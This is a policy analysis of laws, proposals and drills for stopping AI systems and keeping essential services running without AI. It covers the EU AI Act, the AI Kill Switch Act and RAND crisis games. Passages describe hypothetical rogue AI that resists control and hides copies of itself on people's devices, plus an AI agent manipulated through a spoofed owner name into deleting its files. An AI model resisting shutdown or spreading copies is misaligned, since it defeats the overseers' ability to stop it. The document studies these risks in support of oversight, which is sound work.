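Perez checked forty AI governance instruments for binding requirements to stop a system. The instruments include laws, executive orders, international agreements, technical standards and the safety policies of AI companies. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit a particular output, such as sexual deepfakes. The survey doesn't cover every country.

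Only seven of the forty instruments had a binding rule that lets a public authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires the system to be built so that somebody can halt it.

| Instrument | Main stop requirement |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Builders of high-risk systems must make them stoppable, and organisations must suspend a system they have reason to think is risky |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central government agencies can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
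| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require this |
| China, rules on generative AI | Companies must stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |
| China, rules on human-like AI | Companies must limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat |
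| California, AI Transparency Act | Companies must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI content |

The count slightly understates how common stop requirements are in the law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. These laws are much alike, and none contains a stop requirement. If Perez had counted them as one, the result would have been seven out of 28.

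Even so, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to delaying the development or release of a model in some circumstances, but they don't cover stopping one already in use.

A halt may also be incomplete. An AI agent consists of a model, a program that runs it, connections to other software, and the servers, chips and power supply that support them. Perez points out that switching off the model doesn't cancel instructions the agent has already issued. An office that cut off its AI for an exercise might therefore find that payments the agent had already ordered were still going out.

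None of the forty instruments requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. China's rules on human-like AI require a company to tell users before it ends a service, but users still have to work out what to do next.

### The stop button and the backup plan in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers stopping a system, and article 15 covers backups. Both apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits.

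Article 14(4)(e) requires the supplier to let human overseers interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The overseers work for the organisation using the system, and no public authority has the power to press the button.

The Act doesn't define "safe state", and the phrase seems to refer to the condition of the machine, not of the people waiting for its output. A system that assesses benefit claims could halt with every file saved and still leave thousands of people unpaid.

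Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, a system's robustness "may" come from redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. A supplier can therefore make the system robust without providing a backup. A supplier that does provide one could use a second AI model, and the article doesn't require the supplier's customers to keep staff trained to work without AI.

Article 26(5) obliges an organisation to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A benefits agency might therefore have to stop using a system even though the law never required it to be able to work without it. The agency also judges for itself whether it has such a reason, and it is more likely to explain away a warning if acting on it would stop its work.

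These duties may take effect later than planned. Shelby reported in July 2026 that EU negotiators had provisionally agreed to postpone the main obligations for high-risk systems. The new dates were December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products.

### Continuity rules for hospitals, electricity and banks

Many essential services already have to plan for interruptions. Perez's American examples are the security rule for health data, two reliability standards for the electricity grid, and a handbook that bank examiners use. These cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery, but none requires a provider to be able to deliver its service without AI.

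An electricity company could presumably meet a recovery standard by quickly restoring its AI system from a backup, even if none of its staff could do the work in the meantime. But the rules already set recovery objectives below normal service, so regulators could add a minimum level of service without AI, using a method companies already know.

British financial rules come closer to requiring a fallback. A firm must identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, the most disruption it could accept. It must stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby argues that this already applies to AI, because the rules cover anything an important service depends on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, brings AI under similar duties to test systems and report incidents.

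In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, so a bank could hardly call the sudden loss of a model implausible. If an important service depends on one supplier's models, the bank should therefore already have a way to manage without them. The British rules allow the bank to use a rival's model instead, so they do not require that people be able to take over.

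Shelby suspects that many firms don't yet apply these rules to AI. One committee checks whether a model is accurate and fair, a separate department plans for outages, and the two rarely share a list of the systems they oversee. This account is plausible for large firms, but Shelby doesn't count how many have the problem.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill, deals briefly with what happens to an operation after its AI stops. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to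 use that ability.

Such an order could follow a loss of control, or unintended conduct by the AI that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order while it waited.

The bill lists measures for the Secretary to consider requiring, including moving an operation that depends on the AI to "a backup system or an earlier version". Using an earlier version of a model substitutes one AI for another. A backup system could in principle be manual, but the bill's duties fall on AI developers. They can supply an older model, but not the trained clerks a benefits agency would need to do the work by hand.

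The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is sensible, since a badly planned shutdown of one company's models could do more harm than the fault that prompted it. But it also means the case for leaving a model on gets stronger as more hospitals and power companies depend on it. The Secretary would have to take C in the stopping rule into account, but the bill gives nobody the job of reducing C.

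California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a similar clause about infrastructure. Perez found no other proposal that considered the harm that a shutdown could cause.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office acknowledges that the bill also wouldn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In early October 2026 the bill was with a House subcommittee and had one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

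### Five proposals

Several people have proposed duties or practices that go beyond current law. Perez and Shelby each want organisations to have a fallback that works. One proposal would have plants and hospitals prove they can run for 72 hours without AI, and another would have AI suppliers prepare older models to take over from newer ones. In *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests shutdown drills inside AI companies.

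| Proposal | Who must be ready | How often they practise | Standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to sustain a minimum service (Perez) | Hospitals, banks, utilities and the AI regulator | Unspecified | A minimum for each sector | Unspecified |
| Working fallback (Shelby) | Financial firms | "Regularly" | The firm's own impact tolerance | The firm, under existing financial supervision |
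| 72 hours without AI | Chemical plants, hospitals and similar operators | Unspecified | 72 hours within agreed error limits | Managers who watch the drill |
| Older model as fallback | AI suppliers | Unspecified | No serious damage to customers' work | Regulators |
| Shutdown drills (Greenblatt) | AI companies | Unspecified | The shutdown works and causes no dangerous surprises | Unspecified |

None of the proposals sets an interval between exercises, and most are vague about inspection. The US Navy required celestial navigation practice every day, but many ships let it lapse because nobody checked. A requirement with no set interval and no inspector would probably achieve less than the Navy's did.

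#### A duty to sustain a minimum service

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services going when AI stops. The duty would cover only a defined minimum, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies, and would not require them to restore normal service. Separate rules for each sector would set the minimum.

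The authority that supervises AI would need its own plan for working without the systems it might order shut down. If a regulator's analysts used an AI model to review incident reports, they could lose its help just when the regulator had to decide whether the model was safe.

Perez wants fallbacks that are independent of AI, so a second model presumably wouldn't count. But Perez doesn't specify how many trained staff an organisation should keep or how they should practise. The closest the proposal comes to requiring an exercise is its recommendation that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. A hospital could pass that test even if none of its staff could do the AI's work.

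The argument draws on climate policy, which tries to reduce a danger and also prepares people for the harm that happens anyway. Perez supports it with a study in which two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently classified 1,400 AI incidents from a public database. Perez resolved some of the models' disagreements personally and the rest by rules fixed in advance. Removing cases in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213 incidents.

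Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80 per cent. In 632 of them, the system could have been stopped if the necessary legal authority or technology had been in place. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't.

Those 340 cases are the most relevant to dependence, since people may have left a system running because they couldn't manage without it. But they may also have failed to notice the harm, or profited from it, and the study didn't record their reasons. The database also lists only things that went wrong, so it would miss many cases in which somebody prevented harm by stopping a system early. The study is fairly good evidence that harmful AI often keeps running, but it doesn't test whether a guaranteed minimum service would make people stop it sooner.

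#### A fallback that staff can use

An advantage of Shelby's proposal is that financial supervisors already expect firms to test their plans. A firm would list the AI systems behind each important service and work out what it could do if it lost any of those systems. It might switch to another model or supplier, or fall back on a reduced service using people or simpler software. If neither is possible, Shelby calls the dependency irreducible.

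A bank might replace its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. It can go back to the old rules if it has maintained them. If it has scrapped them and has no other way to do the work, the model belongs in the most dangerous category. The board should then know about the model, and the bank should either plan how to cope without it or create a new fallback.

If a bank's records show a manual fallback but an exercise shows that staff can't operate it, the bank has to reclassify the model as irreducible until it fixes the problem. Many of the military and hospital exercises had no such definite consequence.

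Shelby wants firms to set a limit for wrong answers as well as for time offline. Suppose a lender moves into a new market and its credit model is less accurate for the new customers. The model keeps answering promptly, so ordinary monitoring shows no fault. The lender could feed it test cases with known answers and switch to the fallback if the model gets too many wrong.

The proposal is based on existing regulation and invented examples, and Shelby reports no results from firms that have tried it. It is probably the easiest of the five to introduce, because supervisors could ask for evidence of a fallback at their next review. But the word "regularly" would let a firm practise only once every three years, which is likely too rare for complicated office work.

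#### Seventy-two hours without AI

A more demanding standard would require an institution to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed limits on errors. The most detailed version of this idea is for chemical plants, which have independent safety equipment that shuts a process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. AI there mostly advises operators on settings and sorts alarms, so switching it off leaves the basic controls in place.

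The plant would decide in advance what should trigger a switch to manual operation, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable settings or an operator's suspicion that something is wrong. The procedure would then be roughly as follows:

1. An operator at the controls declares an AI emergency, without having to wait for permission from an AI team.
2. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off.
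3. Operators bring the unit to a stable state by hand within a set time, perhaps 30 minutes.
4. Managers record how long this took, how many errors people made and how many staff have taken part in such drills.
5. Engineers find the cause of the fault. The AI then returns as an adviser only, while people keep running the unit and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

The last step would give staff extra practice during the recovery and show whether they could still correctly disagree with the AI.

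The 72-hour figure seems to be a judgement rather than a result from data. That is long enough to cover several shifts and reveal problems that build up slowly, like those the Johns Hopkins clinics had on the third day of their simulated outage. But a real interruption can last much longer, such as the 19 days without Fable 5.

Most of the evidence for the proposal comes from other fields. Researchers have run experiments on how automation affects the skills of pilots and doctors, but no sector-wide study has measured skill loss in chemical plants that use AI. The proposal's main illustration is a hypothetical exercise in which operators expect to stabilise a distillation column in 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer. A plant would have to run the exercise to find out whether its operators would take longer than they expect.

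#### An older model as the fallback

Regulators could instead place the duty on AI suppliers. A supplier would have to prepare a weaker but more trusted model for each important use, and test switching to it before an emergency. If the supplier found that its newest model was helping to plan a cyberattack, it could redirect customers' requests to the more trusted one within minutes. Customers might add human experts as a further check.

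An older AI model kept as a fallback is usually compared to the backup generators that hospitals must have. Both can take over without much effort from staff, but the older model may fail at tasks the newer one could do, whereas a generator's electricity does the same job as the grid's. A supplier would have to test the fallback on each customer's work, which it may know little about.

In June 2026 Anthropic in effect offered such a fallback when it directed users of Fable 5 to an older Claude model. Under the proposal, this kind of fallback would be planned and tested, which would make stopping one model considerably less disruptive but would not help if all comparable AI were shut down.

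#### Shutdown drills inside AI companies

Greenblatt suggests that companies with very powerful AI systems should sometimes shut them down as a drill. This would test whether the shutdown procedure works and reveal whether anyone relies on the AI in a way that would make a real shutdown dangerous.

Greenblatt compares this to brownouts in software engineering. Before engineers retire an old service, they sometimes switch it off for short planned periods. Anyone who still depends on it finds out while the engineers can easily turn it back on.

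This is the closest analogy in the five proposals, because an AI model that other programs call is itself a software service. Large companies often don't know everything that depends on a service, and briefly interrupting it is an easy way to find out. The same method could help a bank or ministry draw up the list of AI systems that Shelby's proposal requires.

Researchers and engineers could pass a drill of this sort by doing other work until the AI came back, so the drill would not test whether they could take over from the AI. To test that, the company would have to give them a task to finish while the AI was off.

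In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest level of concern for cyber capabilities. Perez reports that OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra if they didn't meet stricter security controls, but continued developing the model. A company that had held drills without AI would know in advance which of its activities could withstand such a pause.

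### Preparing before a crisis

Research on AI emergencies generally supports preparing early, but it mostly covers what governments should do to a dangerous system. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to identify abilities that a government could not improvise. They collected scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, threats that combine AI with biology, and threats that combine AI with cyberattacks.

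They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each capability and scenario, they asked three yes-or-no questions:

- Would the scenario call for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also gave scores for how well the capability would work and how much harm it might do to others.

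The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and judged that governments would generally need to prepare 12 of those 13 in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 were also indispensable, so a failure in any one would defeat the whole response.

This makes partial preparation less useful than it sounds. If n capabilities are all necessary, and each has an independent chance r of being ready, then

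P(all ready) = rⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that a government is 90 per cent sure that each of 12 capabilities is ready. If each one's readiness is independent of the others, the chance that all 12 are ready is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. In practice, a well-run government would probably have most of them ready together or not at all, but the calculation shows why somebody should test the whole response as well as its parts. The US Army's artillery rules left a similar gap because they set stricter tests for single gun crews than for battalions.

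Mengesha and colleagues are rightly tentative about their results. They assigned the ratings themselves, at most two per capability, and nobody has observed most of these crises. The capabilities also don't include a benefits agency's ability to assess claims by hand. The study therefore supports no-AI exercises only indirectly, by suggesting that people overestimate what they can arrange at short notice.

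It also warns about exercises that use the same scenario every time. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for people who spread a disease without symptoms, as many did with COVID-19.

Other work mentions fallback as one item among many. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes "degraded or manual fallback" in its criteria for responding to incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives credit for emergency exercises held since 2024 that involved an AI scenario. An exercise in which staff used AI throughout to respond to a simulated AI attack would apparently qualify, although it would not test whether they could work without AI.

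#### Automatic shutdowns and long ones

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. If a system is deliberately resisting control, officials would instead take increasingly severe steps, authorising each one.

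Preparation makes officials more willing to shut AI down, but their willingness doesn't matter for a circuit breaker, which trips automatically. People still have to cope with the interruption, and they may need practice even more because they get no warning. A false alarm would also disrupt their work as much as a real one. If hospitals and utilities could handle an interruption, engineers could set the breakers to trip at an earlier sign of trouble.

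Gruetzemacher also gives a reason to plan for long interruptions. Officials can't safely restore computers and networks until they have removed the threat, because reconnecting them could let the rogue system start again. It might have hidden copies of itself on people's devices. Gruetzemacher suggests that in the most extreme case, the surest remedy would be to replace the infrastructure. That could take far longer than 72 hours, and an organisation could not rely on a few exhausted experts to keep it running for that long.

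These scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper's recommendations for resilience don't include exercises without AI. A shutdown of power or communications would disrupt much more than AI, so an office that can process claims without a chatbot may still be unable to process them without electricity.

### Whether officials would switch systems off

Officials and analysts have practised making the decision in a game. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, began in spring 2025. About 50 people took part in total. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were mostly policy analysts. They played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president.

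Each exercise lasted two hours. Players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they found out that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading around the world.

In all four exercises, players wanted to shut down systems that might be infected. They were much less sure that the government could do it. The government had no clear list of the vulnerable systems, and it would need help from the many companies that made and ran them. Players therefore asked for ways to shut down particular systems instead of everything at once.

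The players also worried about the wider social and economic effects of a shutdown and wanted estimates of them before acting. They discussed backups for finance, food and health care. Smith and colleagues note that the players' requests implied a possible need for shutdown switches and manual backups built into the equipment.

These results fit the idea that dependence makes a shutdown harder to order, but they don't show how much harder. The players weren't responsible for real hospitals or customers, and the story gave them a more obvious reason to act than most real warnings would. The AI systems mainly ran machines and infrastructure, so the game didn't test whether an official would switch off the AI that did a ministry's paperwork.

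Some players in every exercise wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the crisis. This is reasonable if attackers are also using AI, and it shows that even people who agree there is an emergency could resist shutting down all comparable AI. Defenders who had practised without AI would at least know what they would lose in a shutdown.

RAND planned to run the scenario again and give players extra capabilities, such as better-protected infrastructure. Organisers could use the same format to test Gruetzemacher's assumption. They could tell a random half of the groups that hospitals, banks and utilities had recently worked for three days without AI, and see whether those groups ordered a shutdown sooner.

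## What a required no-AI exercise could achieve

No organisation seems to have published how much work people managed during an exercise with its AI switched off. The best available evidence comes from people who lost other tools and from the two withdrawals of Claude models in 2026.

### The cases compared

| Case | What people lost | Warning | Duration | Level | Measured result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
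| USS Essex, 2022 | GPS, electronic charts, sight software | Months | 1,800 nautical miles | One ship's bridge team | Within two miles of track after the first day | Two experts working 18-hour days |
| Airline pilots, 2014 | Autopilot and navigation computer, in a simulator | None for the instrument faults | About five hours | Individuals | 1 of 16 made no navigation errors | One simulator session per pilot |
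| Artillery units, 2019 | GPS and digital fire control | Planned visit | Not reported | Units within a brigade | About 20% could switch to manual methods without help | Not reported |
| Greywolf brigade, 2025 | GPS, radio and vehicle screens, at times | Ten months | 108 hours of jamming in ten days | Brigade | Recognised and reported jamming (no score) | Trainers and jammers at two sites |
| Operation Unplugged | Internet connections (simulated) | Over four months | Into a third simulated day | Six hospitals and clinics | Gaps in staffing, scheduling and contact lists | Time of about 630 people |
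| Kaiser Permanente, 2024 | Network at two sites | About five months of planning | 3.5 hours | One clinic, one dental office | Care continued, but some staff couldn't open the records | Time of about 220 people |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–21 | Some or all computer systems | None | Up to several weeks | Whole hospitals | In-hospital death rate up by about 1.3 points | Outpatient imaging revenue down 44% in the first week |
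| Pentagon, 2026 | One supplier's AI models | Six months | Permanent so far | Whole department | About 90% of classified work moved to other models in 195 days | Not published |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Two AI models | About an hour | Up to 19 days | All customers | None published | Stalled jobs, hurried switching |

People mostly did better when they had months to prepare, but the cases differ in so many other ways that advance notice may not be the reason. Most of the cost was staff time, and nobody published the full cost. Operation Unplugged needed 30 evaluators and controllers in addition to its 600 participants, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine.

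Exercise organisers usually recorded whether people noticed the loss, followed a procedure or found a fault, and rarely measured output. The only figures on harm to the people a service exists for come from the hospital attacks, which were not exercises. The clearest measurements of skill come from individual pilots, and there is very little evidence on how well whole headquarters or hospital groups performed.

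In both AI cases, other models took over most of the work. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon's change of models had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir carried out much of that change, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible. Kane and Chaudhry add that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Losing one company's models should therefore be easier next time, and will reveal even less about what people can do without AI.

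A first exercise would probably expose some easily fixed faults before it revealed much about how well staff can work without AI. The California Hospital Association's *Ready When the Lights Go Out* (2025) presents findings from hospital drills and surveys in 2023 and 2024. Some staff didn't know where the backup computers were or how to log in. Only 43 per cent of respondents strongly or somewhat agreed that they were comfortable keeping patients' charts on paper. Frontline staff liked the drills and asked for more.

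### How much of the minimum service people could sustain

Once an organisation has fixed such faults, its capacity depends on its people. The share of the minimum service they can sustain is

r = min(1, n × q × s / M)

Here n is the number of people available, q is the daily output of one fully practised person working without AI, s is the share of that skill people have kept, and M is the minimum daily output. The formula caps r at 1 because output beyond the minimum doesn't count.

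In an example with invented numbers, a benefits agency has 40 clerks, each able to assess two claims a day when fully practised. It must decide at least 100 urgent claims a day. The table shows r for that minimum and for a minimum of 1,000.

| Minimum daily output | Skill retained: 0.7 | Skill retained: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 claims | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 claims | 0.056 | 0.072 |

If exercises raise s from 0.7 to 0.9, the agency gains as much capacity as it would by hiring 11 more clerks at the lower skill level. That is a large gain, but 28 urgent claims a day would still go undecided. To decide all 100, the agency would need 56 clerks with a skill level of 0.9. If the minimum is 1,000 claims, the current staff could decide only 8 per cent of them, even with perfect skill. Exercises can raise s, but they don't supply staff or reduce the number of people who need a decision.

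The size of the capacity gap also determines whether exercises make managers more willing to stop the AI. Suppose that C in the stopping rule, p × H > C, is proportional to the number of urgent claims left undone. If the agency must process at least 100 urgent claims a day, better skill cuts the number left undone from 44 to 28, so the agency could justify stopping at a probability of harm 36 per cent lower than before. If it must process at least 1,000, the number falls from 944 to 928 and that probability drops by less than 2 per cent, so managers would make nearly the same decision with or without the exercises.

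Military targeting may be closer to the second position. Even if the commander needed only a tenth of a targeting cell's usual output, a cell of 20 working by hand could sustain at most a tenth of that minimum, based on Probasco's staffing figures.

Staff turnover also lowers s. At 10 per cent a year, about 16 of the 40 clerks would have joined in the five years since the AI arrived. If exercises bring the other 24 up to 0.9, but the newcomers, who never learned the job without AI, reach only 0.2, the average is 0.62 and r is about 0.50.

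Nobody has measured s for office work that AI has taken over, so an agency would have to estimate its own value by counting what its clerks produce on the first morning of an exercise. That count might be the most useful result of the first year.

### What eight exercise days would cost

If an organisation spends d of its D working days without AI, and AI normally multiplies its output by g, then

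share of annual output lost = (d / D) × (1 − 1/g)

Eight exercise days in a 230-day year take up 3.5 per cent of working time. People still produce something on those days, so if AI doubles productivity, the organisation loses 1.7 per cent of its annual output. If AI raises productivity further, the loss approaches 3.5 per cent but can't exceed it unless the backlog disrupts later work. The loss would be slightly larger if clerks were out of practice.

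A doubling means that the agency's 40 clerks decide 160 claims a day with AI instead of 80. Eight days a year without AI would therefore delay about 640 claims. If the agency had to shut down its AI once in ten years, for 19 working days, the better-practised clerks would decide 16 more urgent claims a day, or 304 in total. The exercises would have delayed 6,400 claims over the decade, so the number of claims alone would not justify them.

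The exercises could still be worthwhile, because an ordinary claim decided a few days late does little harm, while an urgent one left for weeks might leave somebody homeless. Most of the benefit would have to come from stopping a dangerous system sooner, which prevents harm that a count of claims doesn't include. A requirement therefore makes little sense for an office that uses AI to draft newsletters, and most sense where a faulty AI system could do great damage and the existing staff could provide a good part of the minimum service.

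Eight days may also be too few to raise s that far. In the simulation by Park, Kim and Han, people preserved most of their skill by doing a fifth of their tasks unaided, which would take 46 days a year. At that rate the agency would lose 10 per cent of its output, and few managers would accept that loss without much better evidence that the exercises work.

### Objections

#### Rivals keep their AI

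A bank that works without AI for eight days will serve its customers more slowly while its competitors carry on as usual. A regulator can remove much of this disadvantage by requiring every bank to hold exercises. About three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI in 2024, according to a survey that Shelby cites, so most competitors would slow down similarly.

A joint exercise might also reveal problems that no single firm can see. Shelby makes this point about firms that unknowingly depend on the same AI supplier, and it could also apply to their fallbacks. For example, ten banks might each plan to hire temporary staff from the same agency. But the exercise would probably have to use simulated work, since customers would have no other bank to turn to.

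A commander could fairly ask why soldiers should practise without AI when their enemies can't be required to do the same, especially since Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force adopts a technology. One reason is that jamming might cut soldiers off from their AI anyway. They can also get some of the practice without giving up AI, by drafting plans before they consult it. Colonel Bell, whose brigade developed its own courses of action, said that AI could help test them afterwards, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Doing the work by hand first wouldn't suit the sorting of thousands of drone reports as well, because AI is used there for its speed.

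#### Commanders waive or soften the exercise

Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring that aren't in statute. If only department policy required a no-AI exercise, officials keen to speed up AI adoption might treat it as another barrier. Congress could prevent that by putting the requirement in law.

Exercises can be infrequent when no legal requirement exists. Between 1991 and 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used mock attacks to test whether guards at American nuclear power plants could stop armed intruders. No law, regulation or order required these exercises, and GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, found in 2003 that each plant had one about every eight years. The Department of Energy's own rules called for a yearly exercise at each of its nuclear sites. Its officials told GAO that sites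 kept up their standards because the next drill was always only a few months away. The officials were praising their own programme, but their explanation is plausible.

Some waivers are justified. A hospital shouldn't switch anything off for practice during an epidemic. The law could forbid cancelling an exercise but let an outside authority postpone one for up to three months if it publishes the reason. A real interruption could count as an exercise if somebody recorded how people coped. Google used a similar rule for an internal service called Chubby, which engineers took down on purpose if it hadn't failed enough by itself that quarter.

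Softening the exercise is harder to prevent because a manager can satisfy the rule by choosing a quiet day or an easy task. A manager with targets to meet would have much the same reason to make the exercise easier as the Air Force had at Red Flag.

#### Announced drills flatter the result

The nuclear exercises provide unusually good figures on this problem. Plants got up to 12 months' notice, and many used it to add guards, training or barriers. GAO compared the results in 80 reports:

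| Plant's defences during the exercise | Plants | Failed at least one mock attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the security plan | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As set out in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

The plants chose whether to strengthen their defences, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But a gap of 32 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, and extra guards are an obvious explanation. One official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 exercises, plants used more guards than their security plans provided for, on average 80 per cent more. Plants could send the extra guards home afterwards. An office could also add staff temporarily, by cancelling leave and calling in retired staff for the week of its exercise.

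An exercise with no warning would be unsafe at a nuclear plant and probably in a hospital too. The NRC now runs mock attacks at each site every three years and still gives operators advance notice for safety and logistics. Even when only the details of an exercise are secret, they can leak. A 2006 GAO report described an exercise in which the guards may have done better because details of the planned attack had not stayed secret.

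Advance notice also gives people a reason to prepare, as it did at the hospital in Ulm. Organisers can announce practice days and keep the date of the test that counts secret.

#### A pass may license deeper reliance

Perez cites Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that the policies made algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform. A manager who wants to hand more work to AI or cut staff could misuse a certificate from a no-AI exercise in the same way.

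In the illustration, an agency with 56 clerks at a skill level of 0.9 just meets the minimum of 100 claims. If it then cuts 16 posts, r falls to 0.72, although every remaining clerk is as skilled as before. The agency would still hold a certificate showing that it had passed.

A pass on the exercise should expire when the staffing, the minimum service or the AI's share of the work changes substantially. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people lose and regain independence from AI, similarly recommends that organisations report operators' capacity over time, not only at certification.

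Part of the objection remains. An organisation that can manage without AI has a good reason to use more of it, because it can stop if it needs to. That seems acceptable as long as somebody keeps checking that the organisation can still manage without AI.

#### Other infrastructure may itself run on AI

Clerks working by hand still need telephones, electricity and a way to pay people, and other organisations may use AI to provide these. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a process involving AI can span several organisations and support essential services. Other people and systems may already have acted on the AI's output, so switching off the original system may not stop the wider process.

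An organisation can look for such dependencies internally through planned outages of the kind Greenblatt suggests. Google's *Emergency Response* describes engineers deliberately breaking the company's own systems. Most of these tests go roughly as expected, but the engineers still find some weaknesses and hidden dependencies.

A benefits agency can't switch off the AI at its electricity company, so passing its own exercise would show only that it could work while everyone else's AI was still running. A shutdown limited to one organization is the most likely kind, but also the easiest to handle. To prepare for a shutdown of all comparable AI, a government would have to include utilities, banks and agencies in one exercise. That exercise would probably have to be a discussion or a simulation, because switching off all their AI could cause the harm the exercise was meant to prevent.

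#### Some AI work has no human equivalent

When nobody could do the work at a useful rate, as with examining every satellite image, q is close to zero and practice won't help. The objection is correct for this kind of work, and making people rehearse it every year would waste their time.

A single exercise could still establish which tasks fall into this group. The organisation would then have to find older software, arrange a second AI supplier or decide to do without the output. Perez also suggests limiting the irreversible actions an AI agent can take, for instance by delaying the settlement of transfers or keeping deleted files recoverable. This lowers H in the stopping rule rather than C, so it helps even if people can't take over the work.

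### Designing the exercise

The minimum service has to be set first, because without it nobody can say whether an exercise succeeded. An organisation shouldn't set its own minimum, since the agency with 40 practised clerks could pass by cutting it from 100 claims a day to 72. Organisers should count only correct decisions, and they can estimate how many decisions are correct by mixing in claims with known answers.

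The agency's eight days could be divided into five announced practice days, spread through the year, and one three-day test. The regulator would tell the agency which six-week period the test would fall in, but not the start date. A few people responsible for safety would know the date and could call off the test if, for example, a real emergency had already begun. Practice days would be about two months apart, rather than the three or four months that studies of other skills suggest.

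Real interruptions often last longer than three days. *Residency Program Preparedness for Prolonged Downtime*, by Paul, Bilger and colleagues, describes an American university hospital whose inpatient services went without computers for seven days after a ransomware attack in September 2020. Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026) puts the average hospital downtime after a major disruption at more than four weeks. No regulator could reasonably demand a four-week exercise, but organisers could start some tests on an imaginary tenth day, with a backlog of work and a third of the staff sent home to rest. The test should also continue until staff have returned the work to the AI, because the artillery unit fired the same mission twice at that stage.

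Some tests should begin with false outputs, in simulated cases only, so that staff practise both deciding to stop the system and coping with the results.

People also need a way to confirm that an order to stop is genuine. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker could get staff to switch off an AI system that protects their network by pretending to run a drill. Before the first exercise, the organisation should agree on a way to verify the order without relying on the AI.

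Senior managers have to take part because they would decide whether to stop a real system and which customers could wait. Their time is probably the main cost, as Kaminski said of military exercises. A reasonable rule would void the test if these managers sent deputies.

Someone outside the organisation should grade the exercise. The official who directed Operation Unplugged called it "a tremendous success", and he may have been right, but he had spent months preparing it. GAO found that none of the 104 nuclear plants identified a security problem in their own assessments from the start of 2001 to the middle of 2003. In the earlier mock attacks, defenders at 29 of 80 plants had failed at least once. Both results could be accurate, because the plants' assessments covered equipment and staff screening rather than fighting. But a regulator that saw only the assessments would have had little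 reason to worry.

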